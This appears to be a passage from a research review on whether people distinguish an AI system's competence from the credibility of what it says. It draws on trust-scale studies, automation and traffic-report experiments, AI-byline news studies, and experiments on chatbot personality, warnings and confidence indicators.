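The results also depended on which items were on the questionnaire. In a later study, 168 people rated conversations written with ChatGPT, and the researchers added items from a scale of moral trust in robots. A third factor appeared, with words such as "ethical", "principled" and "candid", and "believable" no longer belonged clearly to one factor. Honesty had looked like part of competence when the list contained few moral words, but adding more made it look more like a separate quality.

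In the study with 44 participants, people read replies to a user who felt lonely, some designed to inspire affective trust and others not. The warmer replies raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and cognitive trust by 0.80, which suggests that gaining one kind of trust can also raise the other. However, comforting a lonely person is itself a task, so participants may have been right to consider the warmer assistant more competent.

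Lai and colleagues began with 14 items, including two on integrity, which covered truthfulness and not deceiving the user. They surveyed 934 adults in China, using 455 for the exploratory analysis and 479 for the confirmatory one. Both integrity items loaded mainly on the same factor as competence, at 0.59 and 0.42, and the researchers removed them, so the final ten-item scale does not measure whether people think a system is honest. Two items were also unlikely to form a separate factor, so the result is weak evidence that Chinese users do not distinguish honesty from competence.

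The final scale has three factors. Instrumental trust concerns capability and stable performance, relational trust concerns care and social skill, and transparency-grounded trust concerns explanations and sources. Two tests of discriminant validity, or whether factors are distinct, gave conflicting results for the instrumental and transparency factors. The pair failed the Fornell–Larcker test because the average squared loading for instrumental trust was 0.468 and the two factors correlated at more than its square root, 0.68. But they passed the HTMT test, with a ratio of 0.71, below the 0.85 threshold.

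Wording may also have helped to create the transparency factor. All three of its items begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if", while the items on the other factors describe what the tools are like now. Someone who does not believe what a chatbot says today can still agree strongly that sources would increase their trust. Once the researchers accounted for the other two scores, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. Averaging this score into an overall measure of trust may therefore count some people's doubts as trust.

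Interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school revealed distinctions that the scale does not capture. One participant was confident in AI for practical help with work but distrusted news written by AI. That comes close to trusting a system to do something without believing what it says, although the two uses also differ in subject and in the consequences of a mistake. Others checked answers against other sources or wanted a human to review them.

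Some scales for automation measure further beliefs separately. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes a 19-item scale that measures reliability and competence together and has separate parts for trust, understanding, familiarity and the developers' intentions. The scale attributes motives to the developers rather than the machine, and it has no part for whether the machine's reports are true.

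### Asking about the answer as well as the source

To find out whether people separate a source from its message, researchers have to ask about both. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* did this for online health forums, using the Muenster inventory for the expert and six other items for the credibility of the information. However, one of those six items, "I would like to ask someone else", partly measures what people would do next rather than what they believe.

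In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked people about both trust in AI and belief in it. In their simulation, 157 people planned a university timetable with a human adviser, who in some versions worked with an AI assistant. Those who had seen the assistant rated whether it was trustworthy, whether they had a good feeling when relying on it and whether they could trust its information. The researchers compared these ratings across versions but did not test whether people distinguished the assistant from its information. With one item for each, they could hardly have told a real difference in belief from chance variation in the answers.

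The study used the Muenster inventory only for the human adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid course, ratings of expertise fell most, but integrity and benevolence ratings also fell. Among people who saw no AI, expertise dropped from 6.38 to 5.37 and integrity from 6.08 to 5.52. Nothing in the simulation suggested that the adviser had lied, so participants seem to have rated the adviser as less honest because of an honest mistake.

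A questionnaire for the booking assistant could avoid several of these problems. It would include several items on whether the assistant can book tickets, several on whether its reports are generally true, and several on whether the traveller believes the report about the 8.15. Each set of items would mix favourable and unfavourable statements. Some travellers would use an assistant that fails and admits it, and others would use one that fails and reports success, so a general good or bad impression could not easily explain every difference in their answers.

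Travellers' answers would still not show whether they check a report before setting off for the station. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews 24 publications on measures of how well people use generative AI, and treats trust scales as measures of belief, not skill. None of the validated measures covered all the skills needed to supervise an AI agent, which include asking for evidence that a job is finished instead of accepting the agent's report.

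## Experiments that change or display what a system can do

Researchers test what makes people think a system is competent or believable by changing the system, for example by adding errors to its work, and comparing people's ratings of the different versions. Correlations between questionnaire answers do not show these causes. Errors generally lower trust. But a single mistake can make people doubt both a system's ability and what it says, and most of the older experiments used trust ratings that could reflect either doubt.

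### A pump and its display

Muir and Moray designed their simulated plant so that a machine's reported behaviour could differ from its actual behaviour. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the set-up and repeats the experiment. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator can set the pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

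The pump could deliver the flow requested, a flow that was always wrong by the same proportion, or one that was wrong at random. Its display could show the true flow or a figure with a constant or random error. Operators worked with all nine combinations. A pump that delivers the right flow but displays the wrong figure resembles a booking assistant that books the right seat but reports the wrong train. In the questionnaire, operators also reported separately how far they trusted the pump to respond accurately and how far they trusted its display. These questions are close to ones about competence and credibility.

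In the original experiment, errors in the pump and errors in the display both affected overall trust. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Operators who trusted the automation used it more and watched it less closely. But on average they left the pump to the automatic controller only about 12 per cent of the time.

Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan and analysed the results of nine, because the other three let the plant crash. The nine used the automatic controller about 64 per cent of the time. The constant errors were 10 per cent too high, and the random errors were mostly much smaller. The table averages the ratings, out of 100, over the three kinds of pump.

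| Display of the pump's flow | Trust in the pump's response | Trust in the display | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.2 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Constant error | 78.4 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Random error | 77.1 | 77.8 | 74.9 |

Overall trust was significantly lower, in the statistical sense, with the random display error than with the true display. Separate ratings of trust in the pump and trust in the display did not change significantly, but they weakly suggest that a bad display damaged trust in the pump at least as much as trust in the display.

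That would make sense, because operators learned about the flow largely from the display and could mistake a wrong figure for a wrong flow. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve students said they had noticed errors, but they could not tell whether the errors were in the pump or the display. Someone who knows an AI agent's work only from its own reports has the same difficulty.

Some of the original findings did not replicate. Muir and Moray had found that trust grew with practice when the pump's error was constant but not when it was random. In the repeat, the opposite happened, perhaps because the random error lowered the students' scores less.

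Perceived competence, the best predictor of trust in the original study, was the second-best in eight of the nine conditions, behind "responsibility". The students rated responsibility by judging whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept up the volume of milk, which has little to do with honesty despite the item's name. Responsibility and competence ratings correlated at 0.79, and nine students are too few to show which of two such similar beliefs matters more.

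### Wrong traffic reports

Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz studied a system that only supplied information. They published the experiment in a journal in 1997 and in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). Forty-eight drivers made simulated trips through Seattle, which they knew, and through an invented city with the same road layout. Each trip had seven stretches, and drivers had to ask the system about the traffic on each stretch before driving it. They began each trip with a possible bonus of 15 dollars and lost half of what remained whenever they ran into heavy traffic, and smaller sums for slow routes.

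Every traffic report was true on the first two trips. On the last two, the system was wrong about two of the seven stretches for one group of drivers (71 per cent accuracy) and four of the seven for the other (43 per cent). After every stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100.

Trust fell after wrong reports and rose again after true ones, but it recovered less in the 43 per cent group. That group came to have more confidence in themselves than trust in the system, while the 71 per cent group still trusted the system more than themselves. Earlier work with plant operators had found that people tend to take over from automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it. The true reports always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the fall in trust, but not the difference between the two groups.

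Drivers asked the system more questions when it was less accurate, an average of 34.8 compared with 27.3 when every report was true. Asking was free, and they may have been looking for reassurance. A researcher who measured trust by the number of questions would have concluded that errors increased trust.

Some of the wrong reports were harmful, with a busy road reported as clear, and others were harmless, with a clear road reported as busy. Trust averaged 68.8 with harmful errors and 71.3 with harmless ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Harmless errors therefore seem to have reduced trust nearly as much as harmful ones. This is easier to explain if drivers were judging whether the reports were true than if they were judging trust in Lee and See's sense, which here would be whether the system helped them reach their destination.

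### The same results as evidence about credibility

*Credibility and Computing Technology* cites both experiments as evidence that computers gain credibility by giving information users find accurate and lose it through errors, and that even small errors do disproportionate damage. However, the participants had rated their trust rather than the systems' credibility. The two are nearly the same for the traffic system, since its only task was to inform drivers, and trusting it meant believing its reports. They differ more for the plant, where an operator could distrust the pump and still believe its display.

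Tseng and Fogg report that large and small mistakes had the same effect on credibility in the traffic experiment, but the experiment compared harmful and harmless mistakes. They also cite it for the claim that people in unfamiliar situations find a computer more credible. In the version published by the Federal Highway Administration, however, drivers trusted the system about equally in both cities. Their confidence in themselves differed, averaging 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in the invented city. People may therefore depend on a system more in an unfamiliar place because they are less confident in themselves, without believing the system any more than they would at home.

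Later research on automation found that trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, but that failures have a much stronger effect (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). The order of successes and failures also matters, so two people who have seen the same number of errors may trust a system to different degrees. Yuksel and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which people who first saw a system perform well kept using its suggestions after it became less reliable, while those who first saw it perform badly refused its suggestions even after it improved.

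### Reliability compared with looks

In the experiment by Yuksel and colleagues, nineteen people each answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each question and a search engine on a second screen. In each set, an assistant with a still picture of a face and a synthetic voice offered to suggest answers to six questions. The more reliable assistants had the right answer to five of the six, and the less reliable ones to three. Each kind appeared once with an attractive face and voice and once with more ordinary ones. Participants won or lost a point for each answer and learned immediately whether it was right.

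Attractiveness raised people's ratings of trust and accuracy, while reliability had no detectable effect on either. People rated the attractive assistant that was right three times out of six as more accurate than the ordinary-looking one that was right five times. The difference in looks was modest, with participants rating the attractive faces 4.8 out of 7 on average and the others 3.9.

People did behave differently when the assistant was more reliable. They spent less time on a question, and they accepted more correct suggestions from the reliable, attractive assistant than from either of the less reliable ones. But these differences partly reflect the experiment's design, because a reliable assistant offered more correct suggestions to accept, and anyone who followed a wrong one had to try again, which took time.

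The two kinds of assistant differed by only two suggestions in each set, which is easy to miss while searching the web against the clock, so the experiment does not show that reliability is unimportant. The drivers faced a similar difference, between two and four wrong reports per trip, but had to rate the system after every stretch of road, which probably made them pay more attention to its mistakes.

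### An assistant that displays more functions

A company can advertise what its AI assistant does without improving the assistant's performance. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, by Mao, Shi and colleagues, tested the effect of displaying an assistant's capabilities. In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users installed a browser extension and opened what looked like an ordinary Reddit discussion of updated COVID-19 vaccines, with an AI assistant built into the page. About half saw an assistant that only summarized the post. The others saw one that also gave topic tags and a fact-check, under a heading that announced three functions. About half of each group also saw a short rationale for the assistant's output. The researchers had written the text with AI models and checked it beforehand, so the assistant's answers did not vary by chance between participants.

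Participants then rated how many things the assistant could do, how intelligent it was and how much it resembled a person. They also rated its ability, its integrity (whether it was honest and unbiased) and its benevolence. Because each participant saw a randomly chosen version, differences between the groups show the display's effects.

| Rating | Effect of showing three functions | Effect of showing a rationale |
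|---|---|---|
| Range of functions | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Intelligence | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Resemblance to a person | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ability | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Integrity | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Doubling a figure in the table gives roughly the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Showing three functions raised the perceived range of functions by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. This was the only effect that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive almost half the time. Without the correction, the effects of showing three functions on perceived intelligence and of the rationale on perceived benevolence would also have counted as significant.

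In the group that saw three functions, 96 per cent said the assistant had done more than one thing, but the extra functions did little to raise participants' opinion of its ability or honesty. The rationale was easier to miss, and a quarter of the participants who were shown one did not report seeing it.

Small effects on ability and integrity remain possible, because Mao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect gaps of about half a standard deviation and the estimated gaps were only about 0.2. The three functions also came with more text, so even the clear result might partly reflect the amount of help on the page.

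The ratings were much more strongly related to each other than to the display. People who thought the assistant more intelligent also rated its ability (a coefficient of 0.65), integrity (0.49) and benevolence (0.36) higher. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more humanlike also rated its benevolence higher (0.34), but rated its integrity (0.07) and ability (0.02) hardly any higher. A humanlike assistant may therefore seem to care more about its user without seeming much more honest.

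These relationships do not show that one belief causes another, because people gave all the ratings in the same survey and a halo effect could have raised them together. The intelligence scale also includes the pair "incompetent" and "competent", so part of its link with ability comes from overlap in what the two ratings measure.

The experiment allows a rough check on how far such correlations can mislead. The coefficient relating perceived range of functions to perceived intelligence was 0.60. If thinking that the assistant did more things raised its perceived intelligence at that rate, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. The randomised comparison gave an increase of 0.13, about half as much. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.24, but we would expect a gap in this direction if a general good impression of the assistant had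 inflated the correlation.

Ratings of the assistant's ability and integrity were related but distinct, with an HTMT ratio of 0.676, well below the usual limit of 0.85. This ratio and the published alphas imply typical correlations of about 0.79 between two ability items, 0.70 between two integrity items, and 0.50 between an ability item and an integrity item. People who thought the assistant capable tended to think it honest too, but there were plenty of exceptions.

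This is clearer evidence of a distinction than the Chinese survey by Lai and colleagues, which had only two integrity items and dropped both. However, participants had not seen the assistant make a mistake or mislead anyone, and the questionnaire did not ask whether they believed the summary or the fact-check.

### When one error lowers both judgements

An experiment that varies an AI system's errors can show that worse performance lowers trust. Using it to show whether people judge competence and credibility separately is much harder, because the same mistake is evidence against both.

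Suppose a traveller thinks the booking assistant has a 50 per cent chance of being skilled and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of being honest. The chance that it quotes a wrong fare is 10 per cent if it is both skilled and honest, 40 per cent if it is only one of these and 60 per cent if it is neither. If the traveller then catches it quoting a wrong fare, the probability that it is skilled falls, by Bayes' theorem, from 1/2 to (10 + 40) / (10 + 40 + 40 + 60) = 1/3. The probability that it is honest also falls to 1/3.

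This traveller keeps the two ideas apart but would lower both ratings by the same amount. In the timetable simulation by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an adviser overlook an invalid course lowered their ratings of the adviser's integrity as well as expertise. This could have been a halo effect, or they could have reasoned as the traveller did.

Researchers can learn more from an error if they choose one that points to a particular fault. If a travel assistant quotes a fare that is too low, and the mistake would lose its maker a commission, the error suggests poor skill. An error that steers the traveller to a more expensive ticket raises more suspicion of dishonesty. If the assistant reports its own failure, the traveller has reason to think less of its skill and more of its honesty.

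It also helps to ask which of the assistant's later answers people believe, because people who doubt its honesty about fares should be more likely to doubt what it says about platforms than people who doubt only its skill with fares.

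## Experiments that change who speaks or how, with the content held constant

Suppose a thousand travellers read the message "your seat on the 8.15 is booked". A researcher tells half of them, chosen at random, that a railway clerk wrote it, and tells the rest that an AI booking assistant did. If people believe the clerk more, the difference must come from what they think of clerks and AI booking assistants, because the words are identical. Hovland and Weiss used the same logic when they attributed the same article to Oppenheimer for some readers and to *Pravda* for others. Researchers have since applied it to AI systems by changing the name on a text, the personality or voice that delivers it, or the warnings and sources that come with it.

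Believing the clerk more can be reasonable, for example if a traveller thinks that clerks' confirmations are right 99 times in 100 and the assistant's only 90. The difference in belief also doesn't show whether the traveller doubts the assistant's skill or its honesty, and few of these experiments measured the two separately.

Assigning the names at random matters because people's own guesses about who wrote a text depend partly on how good they think it is. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 readers with expertise in machine learning rate abstracts of research papers. Some abstracts were written by the papers' authors, some by a language model, and the rest were edited by a model. Readers were confident in their guesses about how each abstract was produced but could not reliably tell, and their ratings of credibility and clarity varied with their guesses. But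 a reader may decide that a machine wrote an abstract because it seems vague.

### The same article with a different byline

News organisations published machine-written articles long before chatbots existed. Programs turned match results, share prices and weather data into short reports, mostly by choosing among sentences people had written in advance. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 experiments on how readers judged such articles, with 4,473 participants. Some experiments changed only the byline, some changed the text and left the byline out, and others changed both together by giving a journalist's text and a program's text their true bylines.

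The table shows the gaps in average ratings, in standard deviations. Positive figures favour journalists.

| What differed | Credibility | Quality | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the byline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Only the text | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

Readers found an article more credible when it carried a journalist's name, but without bylines they found automated and human-written articles equally credible, so their doubts seem to have come from the byline. When both the byline and the text differed, readers found the automated articles more credible, the opposite of what one would expect from the other two rows. The rows come from different sets of experiments, with different articles and readers, so their results can't simply be added together.

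Some of the figures are also hard to believe, which makes the size of the byline effect more doubtful than its direction. Most of the experiments used five-point scales, on which two averages can differ by at most four points, so a gap of 5.1 standard deviations would require readers to agree almost perfectly with one another.

The review was meant to cover perceived expertise but reports results for "quality" instead. *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016), one of the experiments it includes, measured credibility, expertise and readability separately with 986 people in Germany, and the review appears to count the expertise ratings as quality. Quality can also mean good writing, so the gap of 0.3 is weak evidence of whether readers thought a journalist more competent than a program.

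Later reviews found smaller effects. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that naming a machine as the author lowered credibility slightly. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park separated source credibility (trust in the supposed author) from message credibility (trust in the article) and found that an AI label slightly lowered both. The drop was larger when a person had written the article. Readers of machine-written articles may already have had doubts, leaving the label less to add, but the analysis cannot confirm this.

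*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI. Of the 28 that gave a usable result for credibility, most found no difference or one that depended on circumstances such as the topic. Only 15 gave a usable result for trust. Most of these found no clear difference, several found lower trust in AI, and none clearly found higher trust.

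These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The median study in the review by Licenji and Hoxha had about 336 participants. If that many people were split into two equal groups, a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. A small real penalty would therefore produce many studies with no significant difference, and only a meta-analysis would be likely to detect it.

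According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than messages labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The Debrief describes an experiment by Lin and Zhang (2026), with 433 participants, in which an AI label made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. The label made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones, but averaging over all the posts might have hidden these opposite effects and made the label look harmless.

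In other cases, people seem to notice a label without changing their minds about the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages arguing for public policies, which raised support for those policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Readers found the messages about equally persuasive and accurate whether the label named an AI or a human expert, or there was no label, even though 92 per cent said they believed the label. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves but mostly have to trust a news report.

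### A machine compared with an expert

People sometimes prefer the machine. In *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?*, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 220 British football fans a report on the midfielder Kevin De Bruyne. It had scores for ten skills, a map of his positions on the pitch, and short summaries of his strengths and limitations. Only the heading varied, crediting either an AI-based analysis system or professional analysts. The researchers expected fans to rate the analysts' report higher on all three judgements below.

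| Average rating out of 7 | AI system | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Message credibility | 5.02 | 4.67 |
| Usefulness for judging the player | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Attention to what is unique about the player | 4.28 | 4.81 |

The AI label raised message credibility and perceived usefulness, but made the report seem less attentive to the player as an individual. Each difference was between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations. A general good or bad impression of AI cannot explain this pattern, because it would have moved all three ratings the same way.

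The three ratings were nonetheless positively correlated across participants, at between 0.30 and 0.43. Someone who saw only the correlations could have concluded that all three ratings reflected one overall opinion, and questionnaires on competence and honesty could be misread in the same way. However, none of the three ratings was about honesty, and noticing what is unique about a player is arguably part of an analyst's skill. The report also consisted largely of numbers, which people may expect a computer to handle well.

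In one experiment on health advice, people preferred a scientist to a chatbot. In February 2024, researchers in Germany asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. The participants then read the same answers, attributed to either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. They rated the source's trustworthiness on the Muenster inventory and the credibility of the information on a separate scale.

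The scientist scored higher than ChatAI on both measures and also seemed more objective, although the researchers had predicted that ChatAI would do better because people often think of machines as free from personal bias. Average trustworthiness was 5.64 out of 7 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was smaller for the information, which scored 5.38 from the scientist and 4.96 from the chatbot, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

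The study compared a professor with an unknown chatbot, so the professor's title may have mattered as much as being human. A chatbot that a medical school had tested might have done better against a person with no qualifications. The researchers also combined the inventory's ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence into one score, so their main result does not show which of the three made the difference.

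Half of the participants saw the answers appear gradually, with signs that somebody was typing, and the others saw all the text at once. Those who saw the gradual version found the answers more objective and gave both the source and the information higher scores, whether the answers came from the chatbot or the scientist. The researchers had expected the gradual version to seem less objective, at least for the chatbot. They suggest that people may assume a quick reply left no time to make up something misleading.

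Perceived objectivity was very closely related to both scores, with coefficients of about 0.85. Once the researchers accounted for it, the gap in message credibility almost disappeared. But people may have called the source objective because they believed the text.

### An assistant's personality and voice

Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, tested whether a chatbot's personality affects belief in its answers. They asked GPT-4 for landmarks to visit in Iceland, a recipe for garlic and lemon spaghetti, and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. They then had it rewrite each answer as a person high or low in one of five personality traits might, while keeping the facts the same. Each of the 190 participants saw three answers, one written to be high in a trait, one written to be low in the same trait, and one left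 in its original form.

Participants rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, biased and complete the information was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 7. Participants then rated the chatbot's personality. The effect size *r* in the table compares the high and low versions. The last column shows how credibility varied with the personality participants perceived, whichever version they had seen.

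| Trait | Credibility, high version | Credibility, low version | Effect size (*r*) | Coefficient for perceived trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.87 | 0.443 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | 0.63 | 0.120 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | 0.40 | −0.059 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | 0.41 | −0.185 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | 0.15 | −0.035 |

Every assigned personality trait except openness significantly changed credibility. The results for perceived traits were in the same directions, although the one for extraversion just missed significance. Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect, and no participant found the careless version more credible than the careful one.

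Conscientiousness is also the trait closest to competence, and Byeon and colleagues list competence among the qualities it covers. Their credibility scale has no item on competence, so the result does not come just from asking the same question twice. It fits the idea that people believe an assistant more when it seems good at its job.

But the careful answers were better. They averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones, and contained more information. The careful recipe included exact measurements and timings and an alternative kind of spaghetti, while the careless one called for chopping "a few cloves" of garlic. People had reason to rate the careless answers as less complete, and completeness was part of the credibility score. The analysis found no separate effect of length, but an answer can include more useful detail without being much longer. The largest effect therefore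 came from the comparison in which the content differed most.

Another weakness of the personality ratings is that participants gave them just after rating the chatbot's information, so they may have considered the chatbot conscientious because they found its answer believable.

The neurotic answers lost credibility partly because they expressed worry about each step of the recipe and kept adding questions such as "okay?". Byeon and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid language that suggests uncertainty. That would make a chatbot's answers more credible, but not always more deserving of belief. A booking assistant that can't confirm whether the payment went through should sound unsure. Byeon and colleagues do warn that a designer could use personality to make poor information more believable.

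Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, compared ways of delivering health information. Sixteen people asked a chat page, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made robot, all of which used GPT-4, about topics such as vitamin D and dry eyes. They rated their trust in the information after every question and their trust in each interface after they finished using it. Trust in the information was significantly higher with the chat page than with the robot. The speaker did not differ significantly from either.

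In interviews, participants said they could reread a written answer, compare it with earlier ones and work out what to ask next. So they may have trusted the chat page more because its information was easier to check, not because they thought the system was more competent. Many were also more used to reading health information than listening to it.

Trust in the information correlated with trust in the interface, at 0.56 for the chat page, 0.52 for the speaker and 0.71 for the robot. With only 16 people, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so it is unclear whether participants barely separated the two judgements or separated them well. The answers also varied, because participants had live conversations and could ask follow-up questions.

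### Warnings, confidence ratings and citations

In October 2023, a few months before the sunscreen study, the same researchers tested the effect of a warning. They showed 508 German adults the same conversation with ChatAI, and told half of them that nobody knew what data the chatbot used and that its answers might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

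Many participants did not take in the warning. More than half failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data, but excluding them did not change the results. The warning was also general, and everything in the conversation was true, so readers had no particular statement to apply it to. Participants who already liked chatbots rated both the source and the information much higher, with effects more than seven times the size of the warning's.

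More detailed warnings can lower people's trust in AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a short disclaimer with a set of cards that each described one risk of language models. Some versions covered health in particular, and some explained why the models make mistakes. All 500 participants then saw the same example conversations about health. Those who had read the cards trusted language models for health information 0.45 standard deviations less, and the cards about health lowered trust further.

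But the cards made people more confident about when to rely on a language model only if they already knew more about AI. Participants had to rate how important each risk was before they could continue, which made the message hard to miss, and some may have felt that the researchers expected them to trust AI less. The question was also about language models in general, so a person could come to trust them less for health advice and still believe a particular answer about arthritis.

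A system can also attach a confidence rating or sources to each answer, to help users decide which answers to believe. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such indicators with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage. Others had source icons, with or without a sentence about how widely sources agreed, and some had no indicator.

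Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot's responses, each on a five-point scale. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

Before the reveal, people were poor at spotting wrong answers. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63, even though one incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Among people who saw a confidence rating, a high rating raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with a low one, about the same as the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

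The type of indicator made little difference to perceived accuracy. Trust was slightly higher with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, but neither raised trust above the level with no indicator. After the reveal, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from less than 0.1 to 1.9 standard deviations. Among people who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

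The trust question was about the chatbot's responses in general, so people drew conclusions about future answers from a single one. As in the error experiments, a failure affected trust more than a success did. Trust also fell further on average after a high confidence rating than after a low one, perhaps partly because it had started higher. Warren and colleagues did not ask whether participants now thought the chatbot less knowledgeable, less honest or both.

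Interviews with eight users suggest one reason confidence ratings did so little. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or that matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Anyone who reads a rating that way sees less reason to check the answer, even though the system may have checked nothing.

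Another experiment tested how citations, which users can look up, affect trust in a chatbot that answers political questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. The participants, 35 American liberals and 31 conservatives, each saw six answers, which took a liberal, moderate or conservative position and came with or without citations. They rated their trust in the chatbot's performance, including its competence, and their moral trust in it, including its ethics and benevolence.

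Citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, but agreement with the participant's politics affected both. On a 7-point scale, participants rated answers that confirmed their views 0.55 points higher for performance and 0.97 points higher for morality than answers that challenged their views. They rated moderate answers nearly as highly as confirming ones.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring competence and honesty separately. Disagreement seems to have damaged moral trust more than trust in performance, though the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. Moral trust is also broader than honesty, since someone may think a chatbot's view of abortion is immoral without suspecting it of lying. The political answers necessarily differed in content, so only the comparison between answers with and without citations came close to holding content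 constant. Participants saw screenshots, so they could not open any of the sources.

### One screenshot and nothing at stake

The lack of questions about competence limits how these results can be used. Suppose an AI label makes readers believe an article less. They may think that AI gets facts wrong, or that a newspaper that uses it doesn't care about the truth. An editor could address the first worry by publishing the system's error rate, but that would do little about the second. The editor can't learn which worry to address from scales that measure only whether readers find the article accurate, authentic and believable.

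Participants also had little reason to care whether they were right. The friend who wanted sunscreen was imaginary, and a wrong judgment about the snake plant could not harm a real one. With more at stake, they might have read more carefully and noticed the warning or the wrong formula. They might also have wanted to check the answer elsewhere, which a screenshot does not allow.

Most of the experiments measured belief within minutes of a single exposure. Few followed people long enough to see whether the effect of an AI label fades over several weeks, as the effect of a source's name did in the study by Hovland and Weiss. Regular use could also weaken the effect, because users find out whether some of the answers were right. A traveller learns at the station whether the assistant booked the seat, and the confidence rating beside its message probably matters little after that. People rarely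 find out as clearly whether health advice or a news report was right, so their first impressions of these may last longer.

A longer conversation does not necessarily make the source less important. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants debated a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a student. Both groups became less confident in the theory than a control group did. Confidence dropped by 13.8 percentage points among those who thought they were debating a person, and the drop was 5.9 points smaller among those who knew it was an AI.

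The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases, but it wrote each reply during the debate, and people may argue differently with a machine than with a journalist. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the two sides said. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their opponent was human.

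## Surveys and studies of free use

In most experiments, the researcher chooses the system, the question and the answer, and participants cannot look anything up. In ordinary use, people choose the system and the question, and they can check the answer. Surveys record what people say about systems they already know, and studies of use record what people do with the advice. Few surveys or studies of use measure trust in a system's competence separately from belief in its credibility.

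### News from Alexa and Google Assistant

Researchers in Germany asked about both in a study published in 2022. In late 2018, they showed 1,288 students and employees of a large university videos of a voice assistant, either Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant. Participants clicked on a question to start each video. Four answers were small talk, such as a reply to "How are you?", and three were news about the EU's new data protection rules. The news came from respected German media, but the assistants read it without naming a source.

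Participants rated the news on eleven adjectives, including "credible" and "concise", adapted from Appelman and Sundar's message credibility scale. They then rated the assistant on nine statements about its competence (such as "is competent in providing information"), integrity ("gives truthful information") and benevolence.

| Average rating out of 7 | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.64 | 4.52 |
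| Integrity | 3.82 | 3.93 |
| Benevolence | 3.36 | 3.35 |
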